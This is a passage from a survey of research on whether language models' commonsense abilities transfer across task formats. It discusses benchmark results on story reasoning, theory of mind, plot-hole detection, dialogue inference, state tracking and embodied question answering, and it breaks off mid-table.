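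Storks and colleagues built a system on RoBERTa that predicts physical states, uses them to look for conflicts, and picks the story with less evidence of conflict. When they trained it on all the steps, it reached 75.2% accuracy but only 6.8% consistency and 0.9% verifiability. When they left out the training on story choice, accuracy fell only slightly, to 73.6%, while consistency rose to 22.4% and verifiability to 10.6%. They suggest that training on story choice pushes the system to rely on statistical cues. A RoBERTa model trained only to choose the story reached up to 97% accuracy but gave no reasons for its choices.

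Part of this effect may come from the system's design, which would weaken the evidence that training on final answers produces benchmark skill. The system chooses a story by adding up its conflict scores, so training on the choice also changes those scores and can make them less accurate at marking the right sentences. LEAP, a later system from Jiang and colleagues, has a separate output for each tier. Trained on all three tiers together, it reached 97.3% accuracy, 78.4% consistency and 27.6% verifiability, and all three scores were lower when Jiang and colleagues left the story choice out of training. Training on the choice therefore doesn't have to make a system's reasons worse. Still, LEAP could fully justify only about a quarter of its choices.

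Gevers and Daelemans found that TRIP is also one of the tasks that commonsense benchmarks predict best, but they ran it as a multiple-choice test.

*World Models in Words* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models that answer questions about images. In middling models such as GPT-4o, more than 30% of right answers came with invalid physical reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models, oddly became 9 points less accurate when the researchers gave it the correct physical states. Such a model may not reach its answers by the steps that people write down for it. If so, a low score on those steps would be a poor measure of what it understands.

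### What a story model can do elsewhere

Jiang and colleagues built LEAP to study transfer in the opposite direction, from stories to other tasks. They trained it on about 800 TRIP story pairs and tested it on benchmarks it had not been trained on. They trained later versions on about 4,800 additional story pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Story Cloze | CODAH | Abductive NLI | PhysicalIQA |
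|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, no further training | 70.2 | 49.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, synthetic questions | 89.7 | 68.5 | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| LEAP, TRIP stories only | 86.5 | 45.9 | 64.6 | 59.0 |
| LEAP, with extra stories | 90.6 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 68.6 |
| Supervised model | 97.9 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 79.2 |

Trained only on TRIP, LEAP came within about 3 points of the question-trained model on the Story Cloze Test. On the other three benchmarks, it did worse than RoBERTa with no further training. It did worst on PhysicalIQA, which is about the physical world, like TRIP, but has a different format. The Story Cloze Test is mostly about social life, but its items can take the same form as TRIP's, as two five-sentence stories that differ in one sentence. So LEAP's skill carried over to the test that shared TRIP's format but not to the one that shared its subject.

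That pattern fits benchmark skill, but the low PhysicalIQA score has other possible explanations. RoBERTa with no further training ranks options by word probabilities, which reflect all the text it has processed. LEAP ranks them with new output layers that learned from only 800 story pairs, so it may have lost access to knowledge that the underlying model still had. Another possible explanation is unfamiliar content, since two thirds of the people and objects in PhysicalIQA's questions had not appeared in training, even after the researchers added the extra stories.

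The researchers also tested LEAP with parts of its training removed. Without practice at finding conflicting sentences, its consistency on TRIP fell from 78.4% to 8.7%, but its Story Cloze accuracy stayed at 86.1%, so the ability to point to a contradiction was not what carried over. Practice at predicting physical states mattered more, since Story Cloze accuracy fell to 77.8% without it.

The extra stories improved accuracy on all four benchmarks. Most were generated from the same collection of facts as the synthetic questions, and the rest came from ROCStories, which the researchers left out when testing on the Story Cloze Test. Codex, an OpenAI model, labelled the physical states in the stories. But adding these stories lowered LEAP's verifiability on TRIP from 27.6% to 11.3%, which may mean that the model's understanding got worse even though it transferred better.

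But the drop depends on which system labelled the stories. When an older system trained on TRIP supplied the labels, verifiability stayed at 27.0%, and accuracy on CODAH, abductive NLI and PhysicalIQA was only about 1 to 2 points lower than with Codex's labels. Codex recorded more properties than TRIP's annotators had, including some true ones missing from TRIP, such as that a hot pizza is edible. So the fall to 11.3% partly reflects differences in which facts Codex and the annotators recorded.

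Jiang and colleagues also tried adding the stories labeled only by which one was plausible. Accuracy on the same three benchmarks was then at most 1.4 points lower than with Codex's labels. The researchers consider detailed labels necessary for robust reasoning, and on TRIP itself the labels raised consistency from 33.6% to 70.0%. But nearly all of the transfer came from practice at telling plausible stories from implausible ones, much as the synthetic questions had given RoBERTa practice at telling right answers from wrong ones.

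### Learning from instructions

How-to instructions resemble stories in that one event leads to the next. Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020), in *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*, made training questions from 112,505 articles on wikiHow, a website of instructions for everyday tasks. Each question asks which step helps to reach a goal, which goal a step belongs to, or which of two steps comes first. When cleaning silver, for example, a person washes it before drying it.

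The questions about steps and goals have a safeguard against guessing from the options alone, which the Story Cloze Test lacks. To make a question about steps, the program takes one step, such as "wash your hands", and finds three similar steps from other kinds of article. It then picks one of the four at random as the right answer and uses the goal of that step's article as the question. Any of the four could have been right, so a model that sees only the options should do no better than chance.

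For the Story Cloze Test, the researchers recast the questions about order to look like the test, with four steps followed by two candidates for the next. After training on these, RoBERTa scored 13 points above the baseline without having seen any Story Cloze items. The baseline was probably close to chance (50%), since it was at chance on SWAG, a similar test based on video captions. The trained model would then have scored about 63%, below the 70.2% that RoBERTa reached by comparing word probabilities with no further training. Much of the gain may therefore have come from teaching the model how to give an answer.

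Familiarity with the format probably wasn't the only benefit of training on wikiHow. The researchers also trained both models on up to 314 real Story Cloze items, and the model already trained on wikiHow stayed ahead throughout. Any advantage from familiarity with the format should shrink once both models have trained on Story Cloze items. The remaining lead could come from knowledge of which events tend to follow others, although the wikiHow model had also had far more training in choosing between options.

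### Knowing what a character knows

These transfer studies compare tests that need different facts, whereas *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) asks three questions about the same two-sentence story. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. All three answers depend on the fact that a shopper can't see into a closed can. The benchmark has 1,147 such stories, which never state directly what a character sees or believes.

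This compares each model's scores on different kinds of question. Every question has two options, so guessing gets 50% on each kind, and a gap between the scores can't come from one task having options and another having none. The last four models in the table reason at length before they answer.

| Model | Awareness (%) | Behaviour (%) | Judgment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
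| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always correctly identified that the character was unaware of the problem, but often predicted behaviour that only an aware person would show. GPT-4o made this mistake even when the researchers told it to think step by step. In one story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox but cannot see the snake. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control.

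Many of the judgment scores are far below chance, so the models weren't just guessing. They probably judged the purchase by the mould and not by what Mary could know about it. Vague questions probably don't fully explain the scores, since people answered more consistently across the three kinds.

The models improved when Gu and colleagues added the awareness question and each model's own answer to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgment. The models had the knowledge and could often use it once a question had brought it up. This is close to the idea that their knowledge works only in question format, except that it depends on whether the question mentions the relevant fact.

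*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested the two parts of such a reminder separately on the model Jev. Most of the gain came from the related question, and the effect of adding the predicted mental state varied between tasks. A reminder may therefore help mainly by signalling that somebody's knowledge matters. Without a reminder, Jev scored 59.1% on 891 SimpleToM questions, far below its 88.2% on CommonsenseQA. Two other recent models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 49.7% and 67.0% when they had to return only the label of an option.

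Current models succeed at some tasks of this kind. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a well-known puzzle from psychology, in which a character has a false belief about where an object is. GPT-5 gave almost 100% probability to the location that matched the false belief. Such puzzles probably appeared in its training text, unlike the mouldy Pringles example.

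*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than ordinary ones on questions about mental states, and that making some of them reason more lowered their scores. It also found that DeepSeek-R1 did much better on HiToM, which tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, without the answer options. Multiple-choice scores can therefore understate as well as overstate what a model can work out.

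### Finding a plot hole

In 2021, the system T0 chose the right Story Cloze ending 94.7% of the time. Four years later, much stronger models had trouble when they had to find an error themselves. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) tested whether models could find plot holes, which it defines as statements that contradict what a story has already established.

The researchers used language models to create the plot holes. A model picked a fact from the first part of a story and rewrote the whole story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first part to the rest of the rewritten version. People checked the results and accepted 207 stories, and the researchers added 207 unaltered ones. These stories average 731 words, and a second set of fairy tales averages 2,703.

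The first task is to detect whether a story contains an error. The second is to locate the error by identifying a sentence that contains it and a sentence that the first one contradicts. If a story has no error, a model earns credit on both tasks by reporting none. A program that always reports "no error" therefore earns about half the credit on each task. The scores are in percent.

| Model | Short stories, detect | Short stories, locate | Long stories, detect | Long stories, locate |
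|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| People | 76 | 68 | – | – |

On short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the nine English students who provided the human scores. On the longer fairy tales, o1 beat the program that always reports no error by 10 points at detecting errors, but by only 2 at locating them. Longer reasoning helped little. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high improved its detection on short stories from 55% to 63%, but lowered its score for locating errors from 52% to 47%. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show the limits of today's best systems.

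The test also included a DeBERTa model that scored 91% on a standard benchmark for recognising contradictions between pairs of sentences. It scored 53% for detecting plot holes and 4% for locating them. The model compared sentences two at a time, without the rest of the story, so it treated many ordinary changes as contradictions. For example, a telephone that works in one sentence and not in a later one is not a plot hole if somebody unplugged it in between.

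Some of the larger models' mistakes do involve common sense, such as treating a character's bluff as an inconsistency. Others came from losing track of details, such as how many characters were still alive, or from unfamiliarity with fairy tales, such as treating magic as an error. A low score on this test therefore doesn't show which ability a model lacks. High scores may not reflect general ability in future either, because researchers have begun to use the benchmark for training, as *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes.

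Sclar and colleagues also tested models on writing, where there are no answer options to choose from. In one story, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon was still asleep when he chased the prince. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for plot holes in 200 fairy tales and in models' summaries of them. It reported a plot hole in 31% of the originals and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries. In modern retellings of fairy tales, the rate rose from 14% in the originals to between 27% and 53%.

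These rates are rough because the detector is unreliable, especially on long texts, and the original tales were often longer than their summaries. But the dragon's sleep illustrates how writing differs from answering. A model would probably choose "No" if asked whether a sleeping dragon can chase a prince, but when writing a summary, it has to detect the problem without being asked. *Lost in Stories* (2026) extends this kind of check to longer stories, with 2,000 writing tasks and 19 types of error, including effects without causes and characters who forget their own abilities.

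### Whole novels

*SagaScale* (2026) asks models questions about complete English novels that average more than 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the 12 models tested struggled, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Models often did much better when given the whole novel than when given only passages selected by a search program.

Tests of story understanding that use summaries depend less on short answers. *Attention Flows* (2026) matches each sentence of a summary to the chapters it refers to, to compare what people and models treat as important in a novel. Many models had difficulty even with the matching. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can detect false statements in summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. The models it tested did poorly, but none had more than 32 billion parameters.

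It is hard to tell from such results how much common sense a model has. A model may be able to work out why a character would lie to her sister but still miss the lie because the truth came out 300 pages earlier. A good score is ambiguous too, since the model's training text may have discussed a famous novel. SagaScale creates its questions using outside material such as Wikipedia pages, which may also be in that training text.

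## Does it carry over to dialogue?

Speakers tend to tell each other only what they need to know, so conversations rely heavily on common sense. Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues included dialogue in their 2022 list of more realistic tests, but "dialogue" can mean that a model answers questions about a conversation, keeps track of what a user wants, or takes part in the conversation.

*TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) includes a dialogue that shows the difference. A customer wants to rent a house for his six-week holiday, but the agent can only let it for two months. The customer replies that his brother's family would probably take the house for the other two weeks. To follow this, a listener has to know that two months is about eight weeks and that two families can use a house in turn.

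A model answering questions about the conversation needs this knowledge to work out that the holiday lasts six weeks, not two months. The other two tasks require the same knowledge, but without a question to direct the model to the problem. A model tracking the request has to change the rental from six weeks to two months, although the customer never asks for two months. A model playing the agent has to offer the longer contract instead of apologising again that six weeks is impossible.

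### Do models use the conversation?

TimeDial hides a time expression in each of about 1,100 dialogues and offers four options for filling the gap, two of which are correct. A model gets a dialogue right only if it ranks both correct options above both wrong ones. Random ranking would score 17%, and people score 97.8%.

| Training | BERT-large (%) | T5-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 47.7 | 39.1 |
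| 1.26 million gaps in social media conversations | 54.8 | 61.9 |
| 14,500 gaps in dialogues from the test's own source | 70.0 | 74.8 |

The test dialogues come from DailyDialog, a collection of tidy conversations written for research. Training on other DailyDialog conversations helped far more than training on 87 times as many gaps from social media. Part of that advantage probably comes from familiarity with the collection's writing style, since the knowledge about time should be much the same in both.

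T5-large also needed little of the conversation. After training on DailyDialog, it scored 66.7% when given only the utterance with the gap, about 8 points less than with the full dialogue. A person can often answer from that utterance alone too, because a walk to work doesn't take ten seconds or 20 hours. But the models also made errors that suggest word matching. In one dialogue, a speaker asks what time it is and still has time to get to a meeting that starts at three o'clock. All three models in the researchers' example gave a top rank to "half past three" or "half past nine", which are both too late.

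In *CIDER*, Ghosal, Hong and colleagues (2021) measured how much the conversation matters for both people and models. Three doctoral students wrote explanations for 807 dialogues as triples like those in a knowledge graph. In one dialogue, Gordon arrives over an hour late and blames missed buses and a lost wallet. One triple for it is (lost my wallet, Causes, late). Most of the relations come from ConceptNet, but a triple only has to be true in its own conversation.

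In one of the tests, a model is given the head and relation of a triple as a question and chooses the tail from four phrases in the dialogue. RoBERTa-base, trained on these questions, scored 62.6% with the conversation and 56.9% without it. People scored 83.4% with it and 66.5% without it. The conversation therefore raised people's scores by about 17 points and the model's by less than 6. Even that small gain was unstable, since in one of five splits of the data the model scored 11 points lower with the conversation than without it. RoBERTa had apparently learned which phrases usually go together, which is a kind of common sense, but had learned much less about how to infer what happened in a particular conversation.

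### Does practice at answering questions help?

CIDER also tests transfer from ordinary question answering. Ghosal and colleagues gave SpanBERT, a relative of BERT trained on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, a conversation instead of a passage and asked it to copy the missing tail. It found the exact phrase 8.0% of the time, and 28.4% after training on CIDER. The answer format was the same as in SQuAD, so the format can't explain the low initial score. However, the template-based questions were unusual, and exact match is a strict standard. With partial credit for overlapping words, the scores were 20.8% and 42.1%.

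*CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022) provides a larger dataset that allows a cleaner comparison. It contains about 53,000 inferences about lines of dialogue. They cover a line's cause, what happens next, what had to be true beforehand, the speaker's motive and the listener's emotional reaction. For example, when Linda admits she has put on weight this winter, a possible cause is that she didn't exercise, and a possible next event is that she starts a diet. About 80% of the inferences are speculation of this sort, which the dialogue permits but does not state.

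After training on CICERO's multiple-choice questions, plain T5-large scored 95.5% and the version of UnifiedQA built on it scored 95.7%. UnifiedQA's earlier question-answering training had little room to help, because the scores were so high and both models had trained so much on the test's own kind of question. But it didn't help on the hardest questions either. When a question had several right answers, T5 selected exactly the right set 3.4% of the time and UnifiedQA 3.6%. Both had trained mostly on questions with a single right answer, so they may have kept choosing only one.

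Training models to explain stories gave mixed results. Ghosal and colleagues also had models write the inferences themselves, including a T5 trained on GLUCOSE, a collection of causal explanations of events in short stories. Before training on CICERO, its answers were mostly gibberish. Human judges rated their fit with the conversation 2.1 out of 5, the same as for plain T5. But Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation*, used a GLUCOSE-trained T5 to explain lines from other dialogues, and three judges unanimously accepted 26% of its 6,000 explanations as relevant, plausible and not trivial. The prompts may account for the difference. Zhou and colleagues asked for the five kinds of explanation that GLUCOSE contains, while CICERO's questions were worded differently and included kinds of inference the model had not been trained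 on. If so, the model's knowledge carried over from stories to dialogue, but only when the prompt had a familiar form.

Shen, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *Multiview Contextual Commonsense Inference*, tried to build a model with broader skill. They created DIALeCT by training T5-large on about 394,000 exercises made from CICERO, such as writing an inference, choosing one from a list, or putting shuffled lines of dialogue back in order. After both DIALeCT and T5 had trained on a new set of questions, CICEROv2, DIALeCT selected exactly the right answers 73.8% of the time, compared with 72.0% for T5. The advantage grew to more than 5 points when both models had only a fifth of the training questions.

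CICEROv2 draws on the same conversations as CICERO and asks mostly the same questions, but people wrote all of its answer options. In CICERO, a program had produced the wrong options by altering the right one, so "the speaker was making banana cookies" competes with "the speaker is making a chocolate cake". Shen and colleagues trained copies of DIALeCT on each set, with four options per question, and then swapped the tests:

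| Trained on | Tested on CICERO (%) | Tested on CICEROv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 34.6 | 33.2 |
| CICEROv2 | 26.9 | 63.0 |

When a model trained on CICERO was tested on CICEROv2, its score fell by nearly half of the possible total, although the two benchmarks draw on largely the same knowledge. This is strong evidence that the model learned skills specific to the benchmark, because most of what changed was how the options were written. Training on the more varied human answers carried over better, but the score still fell by 7.6 points.

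The researchers also tested DIALeCT on kinds of inference absent from its training, such as a speaker's goal or emotion. They print seven answers and give no score. Some are apt. The model describes David as disappointed when he turns down an invitation to get ice cream because he has other plans, and as excited when he replies that he can't wait. But "emotion" is close to "emotional reaction", which the model had been trained on. The model was also asked for something less familiar, the "physical requirement" behind an examiner's remark that a failed driver can retake the test in two and a half weeks. It answered that the speaker has a good driving record. Shen and colleagues count this as correct, but an examiner hardly needs a good driving record to tell someone when they can retake a test. They also say that DIALeCT cannot write inferences well enough, so these examples are weak evidence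 of transfer.

### The same inference in six formats

If a model knows something only in a particular question format, rewording the question should expose it. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, tested this with 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one, Kailey leaves to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. Everything the benchmark asks depends on who was there to hear it. A model has to:

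- say in its own words what breed Kailey thinks the dog is;
- choose between two descriptions of Kailey's belief;
- list everyone who could answer a question about the breed;
- list everyone who knows a stated fact about the breed;
- answer "yes" or "no" for each person, for both of the last two.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored well on the yes-or-no questions, with 85.9 and 90.3 on a measure that balances the two kinds of error. But leaving out free-response questions, it answered every question about the same piece of information correctly in only 26.6% of cases, even when it reasoned step by step. People did so in 87.5%. Kim and colleagues describe success in one format and failure in another as an "illusory" grasp of other minds.

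The low combined score is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each piece of information comes with about 12 questions once the free answers are left out. A model that got each one right 90% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all 12 right in

$$0.9^{12} \approx 28\%$$

of cases. So GPT-4's combined score is compatible with fairly good performance on each question. The human score is also a little flattering, because the researchers didn't ask people the yes-or-no questions, and people therefore had fewer chances to slip. Still, the random errors would themselves be revealing. Someone who has understood that Kailey was out of the room will answer all the questions about her correctly, and someone who has missed it will get many of them wrong together.

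The errors also depended on the question format. In lists, models tended to include people who had missed the information, while with yes-or-no questions they more often denied that somebody knew it. They did worse when they had to describe a belief in their own words than when they could choose an answer, and often repeated the fact itself, as if Kailey had heard it. Flan-T5-XL, a 2022 model, was still inconsistent after fine-tuning on FANToM. It matched people on individual formats but got all the questions right in only 53.7% of cases.

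These are old models, but GPT-5 showed a similar inconsistency on SimpleToM.

### Tracking what a user wants

A booking assistant records a user's wishes in a form with fields called slots, such as the area and price range of a hotel. Filling in the form after each turn is called dialogue state tracking. Developers normally train a tracker on thousands of labelled conversations. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking via Cross-Task Transfer*, used none. Their system, TransferQA, works as follows:

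1. T5-large trains on eight question-answering datasets. In six it finds the answer in a passage, and in two it chooses from a list.
2. In 30% of the training examples, the question has no answer and the model must write "none". Most of these pair a passage with a question about a different passage. The rest cut the passage off before the sentence that contains the answer.
3. At test time, the researchers turn each slot into a question, such as what area of town the user wants the hotel to be in, and supply the conversation as the passage.
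4. If the model answers "none", the slot stays empty. If it gives an answer and the slot allows only certain values, the model answers again, this time choosing from a list.

The unanswerable questions matter because most slots are empty at any point in a dialogue. A user who has just asked for a hotel has not mentioned a taxi and may not have mentioned a price.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and leisure bookings. A turn counts as correct only if every slot for the service in question is right.

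| System | Attraction | Hotel | Restaurant | Taxi | Train | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier zero-shot system | 22.6 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 59.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 |
| TransferQA | 31.3 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| TransferQA without the added unanswerable questions | 24.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 31.5 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| TransferQA, told which slots are filled | 56.8 | 53.9 | 56.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 56.1 |

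TransferQA beat the earlier system on all five services with no training on tracking, even though the earlier system had trained on tracking for the other four services each time. A smaller TransferQA, built on T5-base, also averaged higher than the earlier system, at 32.9%. On a second collection of conversations, TransferQA beat a fully trained baseline on all five services that the baseline had not seen, but did worse overall.

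Some of this is real transfer of skill. The model had learned to find answers mainly in news, web and encyclopaedia text, and could then find them in a conversation between a customer and an assistant. But it had already seen some dialogue in training, because one of its datasets, DREAM, consists of about 6,000 exam questions on conversations. The experiment also doesn't show how well T5 could have done this before it was trained on question answering.

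The rest comes from recasting the task as question answering. People decided which slots exist, wrote a question for each and listed the permitted values, so the model never had to work out which facts about the user were worth recording. Ordinary question-answering skill was also not enough to beat the earlier system. Without the unanswerable questions that the researchers added to imitate empty slots, the model's average score fell by 12 points, to below the earlier system's. A model whose knowledge works only in question format could therefore have produced the same results as one with general ability.

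Nearly 80% of TransferQA's errors were about whether a slot should be filled at all, and only 20% were wrong values. In one conversation, a user asks for a restaurant by name, and the assistant replies that it is an expensive Indian restaurant in the west of town. TransferQA fails to keep track of who wanted what, and records "expensive", "Indian" and "west" as the user's requirements, though the user asked for none of them. In another conversation, a user wants a cheap place to stay in the east, and the model leaves the hotel slots empty. It seems to lack the everyday knowledge that a place to stay is usually a hotel, although Lin and colleagues suggest that better-worded questions might solve the problem.

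### Do chatbots know why a reply makes sense?

Neither of these tasks requires a model to reply to someone. Zhou and colleagues studied models trained to write replies, and asked whether those models relied on the common sense that makes a reply fitting. In their example, someone learns that there is a buyer for her house and answers that she is happy and hiring an estate agent was a good idea. One explanation of her reply is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy".

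They damaged each of the explanations that the judges had accepted, in two ways. Some changes broke only the logic, for example by swapping cause and effect or changing "causes" to "does not cause". Others also broke the English, for example by shuffling the words. If $H$ is the conversation so far, $R$ the reply, $E$ the sound explanation and $E'$ the damaged one, a model that understands the reply should satisfy

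$$P(R \mid E, H) > P(R \mid E', H) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E \mid H, R) > P(E' \mid H, R)$$

The model should assign the reply a higher probability given the sound explanation than given the unsound one. When somebody asks why, it should also assign the sound explanation a higher probability. Random guessing gets each comparison right half the time.

When only the logic was damaged, five reply generators were right in 46% to 64% of the first kind of comparison and 39% to 60% of the second, while people were right at least 90% of the time. When the words were shuffled, dropped or reversed, four of the five models correctly preferred the sound explanation in 83% to 97% of the second kind of comparison. These four could recognise garbled English but not faulty reasoning. After training on half of the explanations, one model was right about 60% of the time on the logical errors, and a larger version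 did no better.

The test is less decisive than these numbers suggest. "I am so happy" appears in both the sound explanation and the version with cause and effect swapped, so both make a reply containing those words more likely. A model that has learned why people are glad to sell a house could therefore fail the first comparison. Sentence probabilities can also fail to reveal a model's knowledge, as they did with DeBERTa before its training on synthetic questions. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the same models with direct questions about the same facts, which would show whether the models lacked the knowledge or had it but failed to use it in conversation.

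Another approach is to supply the missing inferences. *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models* (2024) uses a separate model to write ten inferences about a conversation, each of a different type and chosen to overlap as little as possible, which the dialogue model can then use in its reply. If the replies improve, the dialogue model may have lacked the knowledge, or it may have had the knowledge but failed to use it, as with the reminders in SimpleToM.

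### When information arrives over several turns

A model can also fail in conversation for reasons unrelated to common sense, such as forgetting an earlier detail or committing to an interpretation too soon. In FANToM, models did noticeably worse when given a whole conversation than when given only the part around a character's absence. The question and the inference were the same, so the extra difficulty came from finding the relevant lines. In 5 of 12 TimeDial comparisons, models given the entire dialogue did no better than models given only the lines next to the gap.

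In both tests the model still receives the conversation all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes a test that splits a complete instruction into pieces. A language model playing the user knows the whole instruction and reveals the pieces over several turns. The model under test replies after each one, without being told that more information is coming. Another part of the system picks out any attempt at an answer and checks it. The conversation ends when an attempt is right or the user has nothing left to reveal.

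By the last turn, the model has as much information as the complete instruction would have given it. If it succeeds with the complete instruction but fails when given the instruction in pieces, it evidently has the knowledge the task requires. The rules even favour the conversation, because the model can try again after a wrong answer. One weakness is that the user is also a language model and might reveal a piece in a confusing way.

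The same method would work for the house rental. Suppose a model playing the agent keeps replying that six weeks is too short, even after the customer has mentioned his brother. A researcher could put the whole request into a single message, and separately ask how long a house is occupied if one family stays six weeks and another stays two. If the model gets the separate question wrong, it lacks the arithmetic or the everyday knowledge. If it gets that question right but fails on the single message, it has the knowledge but doesn't apply it unless asked. If it fails only when the brother comes up late in the conversation, it has trouble revising its earlier conclusion.

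## Does it carry over to embodied question answering and to action?

An agent in a house has to find missing facts itself, whereas in a conversation the other speaker usually supplies them eventually. Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues included two tasks of this kind in their 2022 list, embodied question answering and text-based games. In both, a model's action at each step determines what it can learn at the next.

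### What an agent needs in order to answer

Das, Datta and colleagues introduced the task in *Embodied Question Answering* (2017). A simulator puts an agent at a random spot in a house and gives it a question, such as what colour the car is. The agent has no map and sees only through its camera. It moves or turns a little at each step and decides when to stop and answer.

To answer a question, an embodied agent has to decide where to look, recognise what it sees, remember it, and work out the answer. Common sense learned from text could help most with deciding where to look. In Das and colleagues' example, an agent looking for a car searches for a door that leads outside, because the car is probably in the garage. Common sense can also help with the answer itself. If someone asks how to cool a room down, the agent has to notice the fan and know what fans do.

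Commonsense knowledge is less useful for recognition. Knowing that kitchens have refrigerators makes it easier to identify a tall box in a kitchen, but not to tell whether that refrigerator is white or grey. Such knowledge also hardly helps an agent remember which rooms it has already searched.

In embodied question answering, an agent with excellent common sense can fail because it gets stuck behind a sofa, while one that sees nothing can succeed if it knows enough about typical houses to guess the answer.

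### Agents that lost to a guesser

Guessing turned out to be a serious problem. The first version of Das and colleagues' dataset has 8,985 questions about which room an object is in, what colour it is, or what is next to, on, above or below it. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that averages the words of the question and receives no images of the house. They also tried an even simpler method that finds the most similar question in the training set and gives its most common answer. In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) later compared the classifier with two earlier navigating agents and one of their own. The table gives accuracy in percent by the agent's starting distance from the object.

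| Model | About 1 m | About 5 m | About 11 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall, no images | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Most similar training question, no images | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Word-averaging classifier, no images | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| PACMAN, navigating | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Neural Modular Control, navigating | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' agent, navigating | 52.9 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

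Two of the agents beat the blind classifier when they started about a metre from the object, where they could often see it without moving. From further away, all three did worse than the classifier and seldom got close enough to see the object. Wu and colleagues' agent, the best navigator, got only 2.4 metres closer on average when it started 11 metres away, and then had to answer from pictures of the wrong part of the house.

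Better navigation would not have helped much. Two models scored 55.9% and 56.5% when Anand and colleagues gave them the last five images from the shortest route to the object, about six points more than the classifier without images. Those images may not have shown the object from the best angle, so these scores aren't a firm upper limit.

The blind classifier did so well mainly because the questions repeat. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also occur in the training set, where they refer to other houses. Das and colleagues had foreseen that some answers would be too predictable, and removed questions with a normalised entropy below 0.5. If a question has $K$ different answers, and answer $a$ is right in a share $p_a$ of the houses, its normalised entropy is

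$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{a=1}^{K} p_a \log_2 p_a$$

$H$ is 0 if the answer is the same in every house and 1 if all the answers are equally common. But the threshold still allows heavily biased questions. If the sofa is grey in 80% of houses and brown in the rest, $H$ is 0.72, so the question is kept, and a model that always answers "grey" is right 80% of the time.

The filter also removes the questions that are easiest to answer with common sense, such as which room the refrigerator is in, if nearly every house has it in the kitchen. The answers to the remaining questions follow weaker patterns, many of which may be specific to these simulated houses. The blind classifier's 50% score is therefore poor evidence of common sense as well as of perception. On questions about what is next to or on top of an object, it got only 9% right, which Anand and colleagues attribute to the small number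 of training examples and the wide range of answers.

### Real homes and open answers

A large language model brings much more knowledge to the same task. Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, asked people to watch tours of more than 180 real places, or scans of them, and write questions that a user might put to a household robot or a pair of smart glasses. The benchmark has 1,636 questions, and models answer in their own words. GPT-4 then compares each answer with a person's and gives it a grade $g_i$ from 1 to 5. The score for $N$ questions is

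$$C = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i - 1}{4}$$

A score of 50 can mean that half the answers were perfect and half were wrong, or that every answer was half right. GPT-4's grades agreed with people's grades almost as well as people agreed with each other.

In the memory setting, the model receives images from a tour somebody else made. In the active setting, which uses 557 of the questions, it answers from images an agent collects by exploring.

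| Model | Memory setting | Active setting |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, question only | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, question only | 33.5 | 35.5 |
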